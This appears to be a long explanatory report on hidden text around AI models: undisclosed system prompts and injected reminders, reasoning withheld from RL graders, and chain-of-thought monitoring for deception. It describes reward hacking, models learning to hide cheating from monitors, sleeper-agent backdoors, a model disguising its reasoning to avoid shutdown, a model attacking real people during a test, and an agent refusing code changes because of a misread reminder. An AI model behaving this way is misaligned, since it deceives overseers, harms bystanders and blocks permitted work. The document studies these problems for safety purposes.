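| Tool descriptions: what each tool does and how to call it | The provider, the developer or the maker of an outside tool | With the system prompt, or when someone adds a tool | The developer |
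| Stored memories: notes from earlier chats | Usually a model, sometimes the user | At the start, or when the model looks them up | The user, if the product lists them |
| Retrieved documents | Outside authors, though software picks the passages | After a search | The developer; the user may get links |
| Reminders: instructions repeated or added later | The provider or the developer | Mid-conversation, when some condition is met | The developer, if the developer's own software adds them |

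A monitor gets this text only if its designers pass it on. A provider that runs its own app is also the developer, so perhaps nobody outside the company can read the instructions. Developers who write their own system prompt may not have all the instructions either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, adds its own prefix to requests sent to its models through the API. xAI publishes this prefix.

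Retrieved documents are a partial exception, since many products link to their sources. But *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that a chatbot can merge retrieval, ranking and framing into a single answer. The links don't show which passages the software picked or what instructions the model had for using them. A web page can also contain text that is hidden from readers but included in what the model receives.

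### Twenty-five words between tool calls

On April 16, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks, and its evaluations showed no loss of quality.

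Anthropic found the loss only while investigating the complaints that also led it to the reasoning bug. Its engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. The company says the limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so it might have done less harm in a different prompt.

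Users had no good way to find this out. They could see terse messages and weaker code, but not the instruction, and the new model had arrived on the same day. Let *h* be the hidden text and *x* the visible conversation. Someone who upgraded on April 16 went from

*p*_4.6(*y* | *h*_old, *x*) to *p*_4.7(*y* | *h*_new, *x*).

Both the model and the hidden text changed, so comparing the two outputs can't separate their effects. Anthropic's test kept the model fixed and changed one line of *h*. Outsiders can't run this test without the prompt. They can replace the whole prompt, as Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, but that removes the useful instructions along with the harmful one.

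The same difficulty can arise with any new model. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that Anthropic had cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt because its Fable 5 models worked better with a shorter one. Anyone who compared Fable 5 with their memory of an older model in Claude Code may have been comparing different system prompts as well as different models.

### Grok's prompt in February and May 2025

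In May 2025, people who asked Grok about unrelated subjects on X got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day, in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning on May 14. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Users could read the questions and replies, but not the added instruction. The change was discovered quickly because the replies were so out of place.

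An earlier change, in February, added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed a rogue employee and said the company reversed the change as soon as users began pointing it out, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. This kind of instruction is harder to notice, because an answer that leaves out some sources still looks ordinary unless the reader knows what is missing.

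Knowing about one hidden instruction can also make other behaviour harder to interpret. Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll around the same time, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the May 14 change was the cause. Outsiders could only guess without the exact prompt that was running when Grok answered.

### Mistaking an instruction for the model's character

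When instructions are hidden, a reader may reasonably credit the model with an idea that came from them. The system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the model declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reports entering the parent's request and being offered the same axolotl in almost the same words.

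The same prompt has a new section forbidding song lyrics. That instruction is enough to explain why a request for lyrics that worked on Fable 5 failed on Fable 5.1, though the training may have changed too. Someone who got the refusal might instead conclude that Anthropic had trained a more cautious model. The cause matters because a company can delete an instruction in minutes, while changing what a model learned in training takes much longer.

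When Fortune asked in May 2026 why Claude kept telling users to go to sleep, even specialists had to guess. Liphardt, who runs the robotics software company OpenMind, thought the model was repeating patterns from its training data. Leo Derikiants of Mind Simulation Lab suggested a system prompt. Anthropic's *System Prompts* had included the prompt for Opus 4.7 since April, and that prompt's section on users' wellbeing contains nothing about sleep. This is only weak evidence against Derikiants's suggestion, because Anthropic does not publish everything it adds to the model's context.

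### Text placed in the user's message

Models tend to follow their opening instructions less closely as a session grows, so many harnesses repeat important instructions later, often at the end of the user's latest message. Pydantic, which makes tools for building agents, offers a feature that adds these reminders after the harness has saved the history. The model receives the reminder, but a developer who later checks the saved messages will not find it. Willison notes in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that OpenAI's Codex also adds text automatically at the end of a turn when the user has set a long-term goal.

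Text placed there is labeled as the user's. Vectara, another company that sells agent software, warns in its documentation that to the model "it looks like the user said it". In its example, a user asks how to deploy something, and the harness adds a note that the user is on the enterprise tier, along with a rule about discounts. The model could then reply, "Since you mentioned you're on the enterprise tier...", although the user never mentioned it. A reader of the visible chat would call this a hallucination, but the information was in the model's context and the model was wrong only about its source.

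Claude's chat apps have used such a reminder since at least 2025. In the system prompts it published that year, Anthropic explains that Claude may forget its instructions in long conversations, so a reminder may be "added to the end of the person's message by Anthropic". The prompts do not include the reminder's text. An unverified copy posted by a user repeats the system prompt's instructions on wellbeing and emojis nearly word for word, and also tells Claude to skip flattery.

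According to a commentary in UX Magazine, users saw a friendly conversation turn critical. They discovered the hidden reminders only because the text appeared in the model's displayed reasoning. In a product that hides reasoning, the change of tone would have been their only clue. One user complained that every long conversation ended up being about how annoying the reminders were. These are anecdotes from unhappy users, and long conversations can go wrong for other reasons.

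A reminder about malware caused more practical trouble in 2026. In the forum thread *Regression*, a developer using Anthropic's hosted agents reported that every file the agent read came with an instruction to check it for malware. The agent would conclude that the file was harmless, interpret the reminder as still forbidding any code changes, and quit. The developer paid for each of these sessions. Mowshowitz understood that the reminder was a bug in some deployments of Opus 4.7 and that Anthropic had since fixed it.

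Bolt, a coding product, told its customers that Opus 4.7 might comment on whether ordinary code was "malicious" or "benign". It called this "a formatting issue in the model's output" and did not give a cause. The same reminder was probably responsible, in which case the model was responding to an instruction that customers couldn't see, not making a formatting error.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat genuine inserted text as an attack. In July 2026, Anthropic fixed a problem in Claude Code where harmless updates from the harness set off false warnings about prompt injection, text that an outsider plants to take control of a model. Some suspicion is justified, because users can type fake reminders. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that reproduces the English prompt, names six kinds of reminder and warns the model that tagged text in a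 user's message may not come from Anthropic, even if it is labeled that way. It adds that Anthropic will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions. This rule helps the model reject a fake permission, but not a fake or mistaken restriction, such as the malware reminder.

A separate label for inserted text would reduce the confusion, but only some harnesses use one. On November 4, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that text attached by certain add-ons stays in the user's turn instead of being sent as a system message.

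### Publishing prompts, and reasons not to

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading products. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not.

Anthropic has published prompts since August 2024 and keeps many older versions, so Willison could trace the ban on lyrics to a particular release. But the collection has large gaps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for other chats, and Willison notes that Claude Code's prompt is missing too. He found another gap when he asked Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending conversations. The published prompt no longer mentioned the tool, yet the model's reply included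 detailed rules for it and a statement that they came from a separate block. A model's description of its own context isn't proof, but this one is plausible because the previous published prompt mentioned the tool.

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident and promised a change log. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it also promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. The person behind the May change had got around the existing review. Someone who can do that can probably also leave the public copy untouched, so publication is a better safeguard against approved changes than against unauthorised ones.

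Change logs often paraphrase instructions instead of quoting them. According to a Claude Code entry from November 6, 2026, the instructions changed for cases where safeguards stop one of the model's helper agents. The model should then retry with a narrower request or inform the user, and not do the work itself. The entry could explain why an agent began behaving differently that week, but it omits the exact wording, which someone would need to test the effect. The controls Anthropic added after the April incident are mostly internal. They include a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and a more gradual release of risky changes.

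The most direct remedy for hidden memories is to show them to the user. Since August 2026, Claude's settings have listed everything it remembers and let users edit or delete each item, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Memory is on by default for individual plans and off for organisations, and sensitive topics such as health are left out unless the user includes them. The list shows only current memories, so if a user deletes one after getting an odd answer, the list can no longer help explain that answer unless the product also recorded which memories it had inserted. Someone who shares a chat may not realise that a memory shaped it, and Panfilov and colleagues suggest such memories as one source of the private details they found in encrypted reasoning.

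*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) lists security and intellectual property among companies' reasons for keeping prompts secret, and Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* calls system prompts the "secret sauce" of AI products. The commercial argument for secrecy is strongest for a small developer whose product is largely a good prompt on someone else's model. It is weaker for a provider like Anthropic, which has published its prompts for years and remained competitive. Secrecy is hard to maintain because a model may reveal its instructions when asked. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) reports that many models are therefore instructed to refuse.

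The security argument for hiding added text is much stronger for some text than for the rest. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes an instruction not to explain which cues led to a refusal on child-safety grounds, because describing the boundary teaches people how to get around it. That is a good reason to withhold a filter's exact triggers, but not a word limit or the fact that a product has added a reminder to someone's message.

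Regulators have started to ask companies to disclose hidden instructions. The EU's code of practice for AI commits the companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* suggests a narrower duty to disclose hidden policies that systematically favour certain people, organisations, arguments or ways of framing an issue. The duty is modelled on the transparency rules for recommender systems in the EU's Digital Services Act. It would have covered Grok's instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump, but not Claude Code's 25-word limit.

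## Training when the grader sees only part of the text

Hidden text also matters during training. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes attempts with high rewards more likely. The grader may be a person, another language model or a program that runs tests on code. Developers often don't show the grader the model's reasoning.

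### Scoring the answer alone

For a request *x*, the model writes its reasoning *z* and then its answer *y*. Software strips out *z* and passes the rest to the grader, which returns a reward *R*(*y*). The training algorithm then uses the whole sequence, including *z*, to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). Users and outside developers see none of this, so they know what the grader reads only if the company tells them.

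*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is an early documented example. The researchers trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some of these models reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers removed before a preference model (a model that predicts which responses people prefer) scored the answer. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, as the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts.

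The main safety argument for this arrangement, which OpenAI made for o1, is that reasoning is more useful to a monitor if nobody trains it to look good. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They call a model monitorable when a reader can spot misconduct, such as an intention to cheat, in its reasoning.

### Why unread reasoning still changes

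The model produces *z* and then *y* with probability *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*). Training tries to raise the average reward,

*J* = Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) · *R*(*y*), summed over *z* and *y*.

The gradient ∇*J* gives the direction in which to change the weights so that *J* rises fastest. For any probability, ∇*p* = *p* · ∇log *p*, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

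∇*J* = E[*R*(*y*) · (∇log *p*(*z* | *x*) + ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*))],

where E is the average over the model's attempts. The reward multiplies both terms in the bracket, so a high score for the answer also makes the reasoning before it more likely.

Suppose a model uses two styles of reasoning equally often. Answers that follow the first style earn 0.9 on average, and answers that follow the second earn 0.5, so the overall average is 0.7. Each style has a logit, a number that sets how likely the model is to choose it. The gradient on the first style's logit is

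0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.1,

and on the second style's logit it is −0.1. After one update with a step size of 1, the model chooses the first style about 55% of the time, though no grader has read either style.

The calculation is the same whatever makes the first style better, whether that is checking the arithmetic or planning how to fool the grader. If both styles led to equally good answers, the gradient would be zero, and the reward wouldn't favor the style that people can follow. Korbak and colleagues warn that a lot of training on results alone could therefore let reasoning drift away from readable English.

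### Penalising bad thoughts

A developer could instead let a grader read the reasoning and penalise signs of misconduct. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025 when training a reasoning model on programming tasks where it could cheat by getting the tests to pass without solving the problem. A second model monitored the reasoning, and the researchers lowered the reward when it found an intention to cheat. The model being trained learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention, so the monitor missed the cheating.

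Suppose cheating earns a reward of 1, honest work on a hard problem earns 0.3 on average, and stating an intention to cheat subtracts 0.5. A model then gets 0.5 for cheating openly, 0.3 for working honestly, and 1 for cheating without mentioning it. The penalty reduces the reward for open cheating but leaves silent cheating as the best option.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) built similar tests for a small open-weight model, Qwen 7B. In one, the grader accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem, and a monitor checked the reasoning for signs that the model was exploiting this. The model learned to write working that looked genuine and then give a negative number.

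In another test, the model wrote short Python programs and saw two of the three checks that a correct program should pass. It could earn the reward by writing code that worked only for those two. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, reused this set-up to train a model to pass the visible checks while evading a monitor. The group deliberately picked a version from the training run that hid its cheating well, so the results illustrate a severe case rather than a typical one. That version cheated on 86.3% of attempts, and the monitor, which read only the reasoning, caught 1.4% of the cheats.

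### Training on answers can also hide things

A grader that doesn't see the reasoning can't penalize it directly, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025) found that the reasoning can still become less revealing and proposed two mechanisms for this.

Training can change a model's reasoning in two ways even when the grader sees only the answer. First, the score affects the gradient for the reasoning as well as the answer. If the grader marks down answers that mention a shortcut, training makes reasoning about the shortcut rarer, because such reasoning tends to lead to those answers. The second way is spillover. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to make its answers look safe may start making its reasoning look safe too.

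The paper tested a remedy for each. Developers can have one model write the reasoning and another write the answer, so that training the second does not alter the first. They can also split the reward into a part for doing the task and a part for how the answer looks, and apply the second part only to the answer's tokens:

E[*R*_task · (∇log *p*(*z* | *x*) + ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)) + *R*_look · ∇log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*)].

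The penalty then no longer affects the reasoning through the term for *z*, though it can still do so through shared weights. According to the paper, the remedies gave a better combination of task performance and monitorable reasoning than ordinary training.

There are also less direct routes. Korbak and colleagues point out that if people see the reasoning while they rate answers, it may influence their ratings, and a preference model trained on those ratings passes the influence on without reading the reasoning itself. Developers may also use a monitor to find training tasks that reward cheating, then fix those tasks and train again. Repeating this can favour models whose cheating the monitor missed.

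A model's reasoning may also leave out the cause of a decision when the model is under no pressure to hide it. *Do models say what they learn?* used reinforcement learning to give a 7-billion-parameter chat model simple biases in loan decisions, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide entirely by nationality or another such attribute, but rarely mentioned that attribute in its reasoning. A model can apply a rule this simple without writing out any steps, so the result is only weak evidence about hard tasks, where a model has to use its reasoning to reach the answer.

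### Graders that saw reasoning by accident

OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning directly, and cites its finding about penalised reasoning as the reason. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT is short for chain of thought), the company disclosed that it had broken this policy by mistake. A new automated check of past training runs found that graders had received reasoning from GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models, but not from GPT-5.5.

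Anthropic had already reported similar mistakes. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, collects three of them in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

| Model | What happened | Share of training affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Unclear priorities about whether to keep reasoning from graders | No figure |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Technical error, mostly near the end of training | Under 0.01% of samples |
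| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | A later technical error, unnoticed for a long time | About 8% of episodes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Some graders received the reasoning | 1.5% of attempts |

OpenAI found no clear drop in how well monitors could use the reasoning, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It compared graders with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measured effect on the rewards. Its standard monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no change in the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood saw a draft of OpenAI's analysis before publication and assessed the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

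This makes a large effect unlikely, but both tests could still have missed a rare one. In a hypothetical case from Redwood, suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that went to an affected grader, and the grader lowered the reward only for those. It would then penalize 1.5% × 0.1% of attempts, or 15 in every million. (Redwood's text gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same.

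Whether so few attempts could teach a model anything depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret. Redwood thinks even a tiny fraction of that total could exceed the training in almost all published research on the subject. OpenAI's own experiments are somewhat reassuring, because all but one applied pressure to more samples than any released model had received, without changing the properties under study. But the experiments studied properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and a rare admission might disappear faster. Redwood concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. It estimated a roughly 3% chance that they had learned to suppress signs of bad goals.

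Redwood says the 8% error significantly reduces confidence that the reasoning of Anthropic's models would reveal any intention to misbehave. It adds that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning when arguing that the models were safe. The error matters less to that argument than it would to OpenAI's, because OpenAI treats monitorability as a core part of its safety arguments.

Redwood suggests that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance of finding at least one among 100 is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, the chance is only about 1%. An automated test can check far more inputs. It changes only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and checks whether the reward changes by more than the grader's usual random variation. If it does, the reasoning must be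 reaching the grader.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar and colleagues take the opposite approach and train the reasoning directly, in a separate stage after the main training. They reward the reasoning for being informative about the answer rather than for looking good. This stage uses no monitor and no examples labelled as good or bad.

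Anwar and colleagues build on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In an earlier paper, they proved a limit on what a monitor can gain from reading a model's reasoning. Let *I* be the mutual information between the reasoning and some property of the answer, such as whether a program cheats, for a reader who already knows the request. The best monitor that reads the reasoning can be at most √(2*I*) more accurate than the best monitor that reads only the request. Accuracy can therefore rise by at most 20 percentage points if *I* is 0.02, and not at all if *I* is zero.

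Since developers may not know in advance what a monitor should look for, the method uses the whole answer instead of one property. The model writes *n* pieces of reasoning for the same request, each followed by an answer. The reward for a piece of reasoning *z* and its answer *y* is

*r* = (1/|*y*|) · [log *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) − log((1/*n*) Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*ₖ))],

where |*y*| is the length of the answer in tokens and the sum runs over all *n* pieces of reasoning. Take two pieces of reasoning and a one-token answer. If the answer has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8/0.5), about 0.47. If it is equally likely after both, the reward is zero, because someone who read the reasoning would be no better at predicting the answer.

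The model could exploit this reward by inventing a private code in which harmless phrases stand for particular answers. The method therefore also penalises changes to *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), so that a given piece of reasoning keeps leading to roughly the same answers as before. It also caps high rewards, which makes training concentrate on the least informative reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues first applied the method to the Python model that had learned to hide its cheating. The monitor stayed the same throughout.

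| Version of the model | Attempts that cheated | Correct programs | Cheats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Without the penalty for changed meanings | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The share of all attempts that were undetected cheats fell from about 85% to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than three in five of the remaining cheats, so even after training, the model's reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating. The last row shows that longer reasoning explains little of the improvement.

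A second test used a customer-support agent based on gpt-oss-120b. Haskins and colleagues had designed documents that taught such a model to conceal product defects and told it that a monitor would have it shut down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. The model learned to disguise its reasoning, although the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning and no grader penalised the reasoning. In conversations about defective products, it denied the defect 55.6% of the time, and a monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After the new training, it denied the defect 24.5% of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

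The researchers also tried to restore the monitorability of reasoning that they had shortened to save money. A length penalty had lowered the model's monitorability on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, as rated by another model. The new training recovered 56% of that drop while keeping 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the drop.

This training also helped models whose reasoning had not been damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor that read part of the reasoning had to predict whether the answer would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers so that guessing scores 50%, rose from 64–68% to 70–75%. The evidence that the reasoning influenced the answers more is weaker. On the science questions, the share of reasoning texts with at least one passage that clearly changed the likely answer rose from 37.4%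 to at most 41.9% for the shortened model, well within the margin of error.

### Whether to train reasoning at all

These results don't show whether a developer should use the method on a leading model. All the tests used open-weight models and mostly short tasks. Extending the method to agents that take many steps would take a lot of compute, because it has to score each answer against several alternative pieces of reasoning. Anwar and colleagues also don't know how well the gains would persist under further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. The penalty for changed meanings discourages new private codes but would tend to preserve one that the model already used.

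One advantage of leaving reasoning alone is that a developer can check it with an automated test of whether the grader received any reasoning. It is much harder to establish that a reward for informative reasoning has had no bad side effects. Training for a high monitorability score also makes the score less useful as independent evidence. Korbak and colleagues still do not rule out direct pressure entirely. They think some forms of it might make models much safer, and that a developer could then reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability.

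A ban on grading reasoning is also not enough by itself to keep the reasoning monitorable. The customer-support agent learned from documents alone to disguise its reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. Better base models can also solve more problems without writing any reasoning. OpenAI relied on indirect measures, but it expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

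Redwood also suspects that spillover from training on answers does more harm than the occasional accidental grading of reasoning, and warns against focusing too much on preventing such accidents. Developers have good reason to keep ordinary graders from seeing reasoning, since penalising bad thoughts can teach a model to hide them. They can still try rewarding informative reasoning in a separate copy of a model, and test that copy with monitors and tasks not used in its training.

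## Detecting deception with and without the hidden text

Monitors, like the graders used in training, often have to judge a run without seeing the model's raw reasoning. Researchers measure how much that reasoning would help by giving monitors different amounts of it and counting how often they catch deception.

A model deceives someone when it tries to make them believe something that its context indicates is false. For example, it might report that all tests passed after a tool result showed three failures. Intentions are hard to label, so most experiments instead look for something researchers can plant and count, such as a secret second task or a sabotaged program.

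### Catches and false alarms

A monitor typically gives each transcript *T* a suspicion score *s*(*T*) and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold *t*. Two rates describe how well this works:

true positive rate = *P*(*s*(*T*) ≥ *t* | the run is deceptive),

false positive rate = *P*(*s*(*T*) ≥ *t* | the run is honest).

A monitor's true positive rate is the share of deceptive runs it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of honest runs it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a run tends to raise both, so the true positive rate means little without the false positive rate. Good comparisons hold the false positive rate fixed and vary what the monitor can read.

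Deception is probably rare in ordinary use, so false alarms are a bigger problem than a low false positive rate suggests. In an invented example, a service handles 10,000 runs, of which 10 are deceptive, and its monitor has a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor would wrongly flag about 100 honest runs and catch at most 10 deceptive ones.

| | Actions and answers only | With raw reasoning |
|---|---|---|
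| Deceptive runs caught | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Deceptive runs missed | 6 | 1 |
| False alarms | About 100 | About 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 3.8% | 8.3% |

At a 1% false positive rate, the 9,990 honest runs produce about 100 false alarms whether or not the monitor can read the reasoning. Access to the reasoning therefore hardly changes the reviewers' workload, but it lets the monitor catch five more deceptive runs. The reviewers need the reasoning too, because someone who sees only the actions may dismiss a real case after reading dozens of false alarms.

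Nobody knows how many runs are deceptive in real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to count how often models cheated in its own tests. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by running it on examples people had found by hand. AISI still treats the counts as lower bounds.

### Actions, summaries and raw reasoning

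Anwar and colleagues cite three studies, including OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), which found that access to reasoning often makes monitoring substantially better. A month later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a direct comparison in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). OpenAI had given METR the raw reasoning of some of its models.

Each agent in METR's test had a main task, such as identifying a molecule from a description of its spectrum. It also had a side task, such as installing software with a known security hole, to complete without alerting a monitor, which was another language model. There were six main tasks and nine side tasks. The monitor received the main task and a transcript of the run, but not the instruction about the side task, and estimated the probability that something was wrong. METR set the alarm threshold so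 that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent had only a main task.

With GPT-5 as the agent, several monitors caught an average of 52% of successful side tasks when its reasoning was hidden and 80% when they could read it. The 5% false positive rate would be a burden in practice, since it would mean about 500 false alarms in the 10,000-run service.

The strongest monitor, GPT-5 itself, caught nearly every run with a long or obvious side task. Most of the runs it missed were ones in which the agent could do most of the side task in its reasoning and then only had to write a few words or a number to a file. The actions in these runs contain very little evidence, and METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could be expected to catch such runs without the reasoning.

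METR calls the work early-stage, and it covered only a small number of tasks. Nobody had trained or prompted the agents to conceal anything in their reasoning, and they often discussed the side task openly. The catch rate may therefore be lower than 80% for a model that writes less about what it is doing.

Summaries of reasoning have been studied much less. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR had only summaries, and they improved monitors' catch rate much less than GPT-5's raw reasoning did. The summaries may have left out the evidence, but monitors caught Sonnet very often from its outputs alone, so there was also less room for improvement. The two agents' results cover different mixes of runs, and METR warns against comparing them directly.

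In a good test, the same monitors would check three versions of the same runs (without reasoning, with the summary and with the raw text), and their detection rates would be compared at the same false positive rate. Providers have all three versions and could run this test, but few measurements have been published. Until there are more, developers have little basis for assuming that a summary gives most of the protection of the raw text. In the pentagon problem described earlier, the summary omitted the sentence in which the model recognised the question, which someone checking for memorised answers would need to see.

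### When more text makes a monitor worse

Monitors can do worse when they are given more text. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* found that monitors with less information often outperformed those with the full sequence of reasoning and tool calls. An ideal monitor would never do worse with more text, because it could always ignore the addition.

Some of GPT-4o's failures on METR's transcripts may help explain this. It missed a combinatorics problem that an agent had solved in the middle of a long machine-learning task. In another run, it identified that the agent had downloaded and run a tool for finding security weaknesses, but judged that this could be part of the main task. More text gives a monitor more to search through, and text that includes the agent's reasoning also gives it more possible excuses for what it finds.

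One remedy is an "extract-and-evaluate" monitor, which first picks out the relevant passages and then judges only those. On a test of sabotaged programming tasks, with the small model GPT-4.1 mini as the monitor, this raised the detection rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method. In other settings it was sometimes better and sometimes only about as good. The first step still requires the raw text, so the result supports filtering the reasoning but not withholding it.

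### Hidden reasoning and unfaithful reasoning

A monitor that has every word the model wrote may still not learn why the model acted, because the reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out or misstates what led to the answer. This is a separate problem from hidden reasoning, which the model wrote but the monitor does not have.

| What happened | Would raw access help the monitor? |
|---|---|
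| The reasoning states the cause, but the monitor lacks the reasoning | Yes |
| The reasoning leaves out the cause or gives a false one | Little, and it may mislead |
| The model wrote no reasoning | No |

The best-known experiments on unfaithful reasoning appear in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor had chosen a particular answer, or the answer itself in what looked like the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

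Someone reading all of Claude's reasoning would have missed the hint's influence about three times out of four. But, as with the biased loan decisions in the previous section, the task required no written steps, so the experiment is weaker evidence about harmful acts that take planning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. Text is faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning. When a harmful action requires reasoning, monitoring only needs the incriminating part to appear in a form the monitor can read, even if the rest of the text is inaccurate.

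Newer experiments with similar cues have found the omission in the final answer instead. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass each token through the same layers several times, which lets them do more computation without writing more. Monitors that read only the final answer did much worse than those that read only the reasoning or all the messages. In several examples from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small model, more passes led to shorter answers that no longer linked the conclusion to the cue, although the reasoning still stated the link. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and do not treat them as evidence of deliberate concealment. In those cases, anyone with access to the raw reasoning could have seen the link.

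Reading the hidden text would have helped less with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In its report on the model, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI described a decrease in "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior" in Astra's reasoning. Astra often wrote shorter reasoning that omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needs, and sometimes wrote none. OpenAI also found that Astra could change its reasoning to reduce detection if someone told it that a monitor was present or instructed it to avoid one.

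A model's reasoning can also be long and readable but wrong. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

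A monitor that accepted the stated reasoning would classify such an attack as a harmless move in an exercise. It is hard to tell whether the false belief caused the attack or only accompanied it. Asking the model directly does not settle this either, because the question changes the working context, and a model that answers correctly when asked may not have raised the question during the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

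### Missing context that looks like deception

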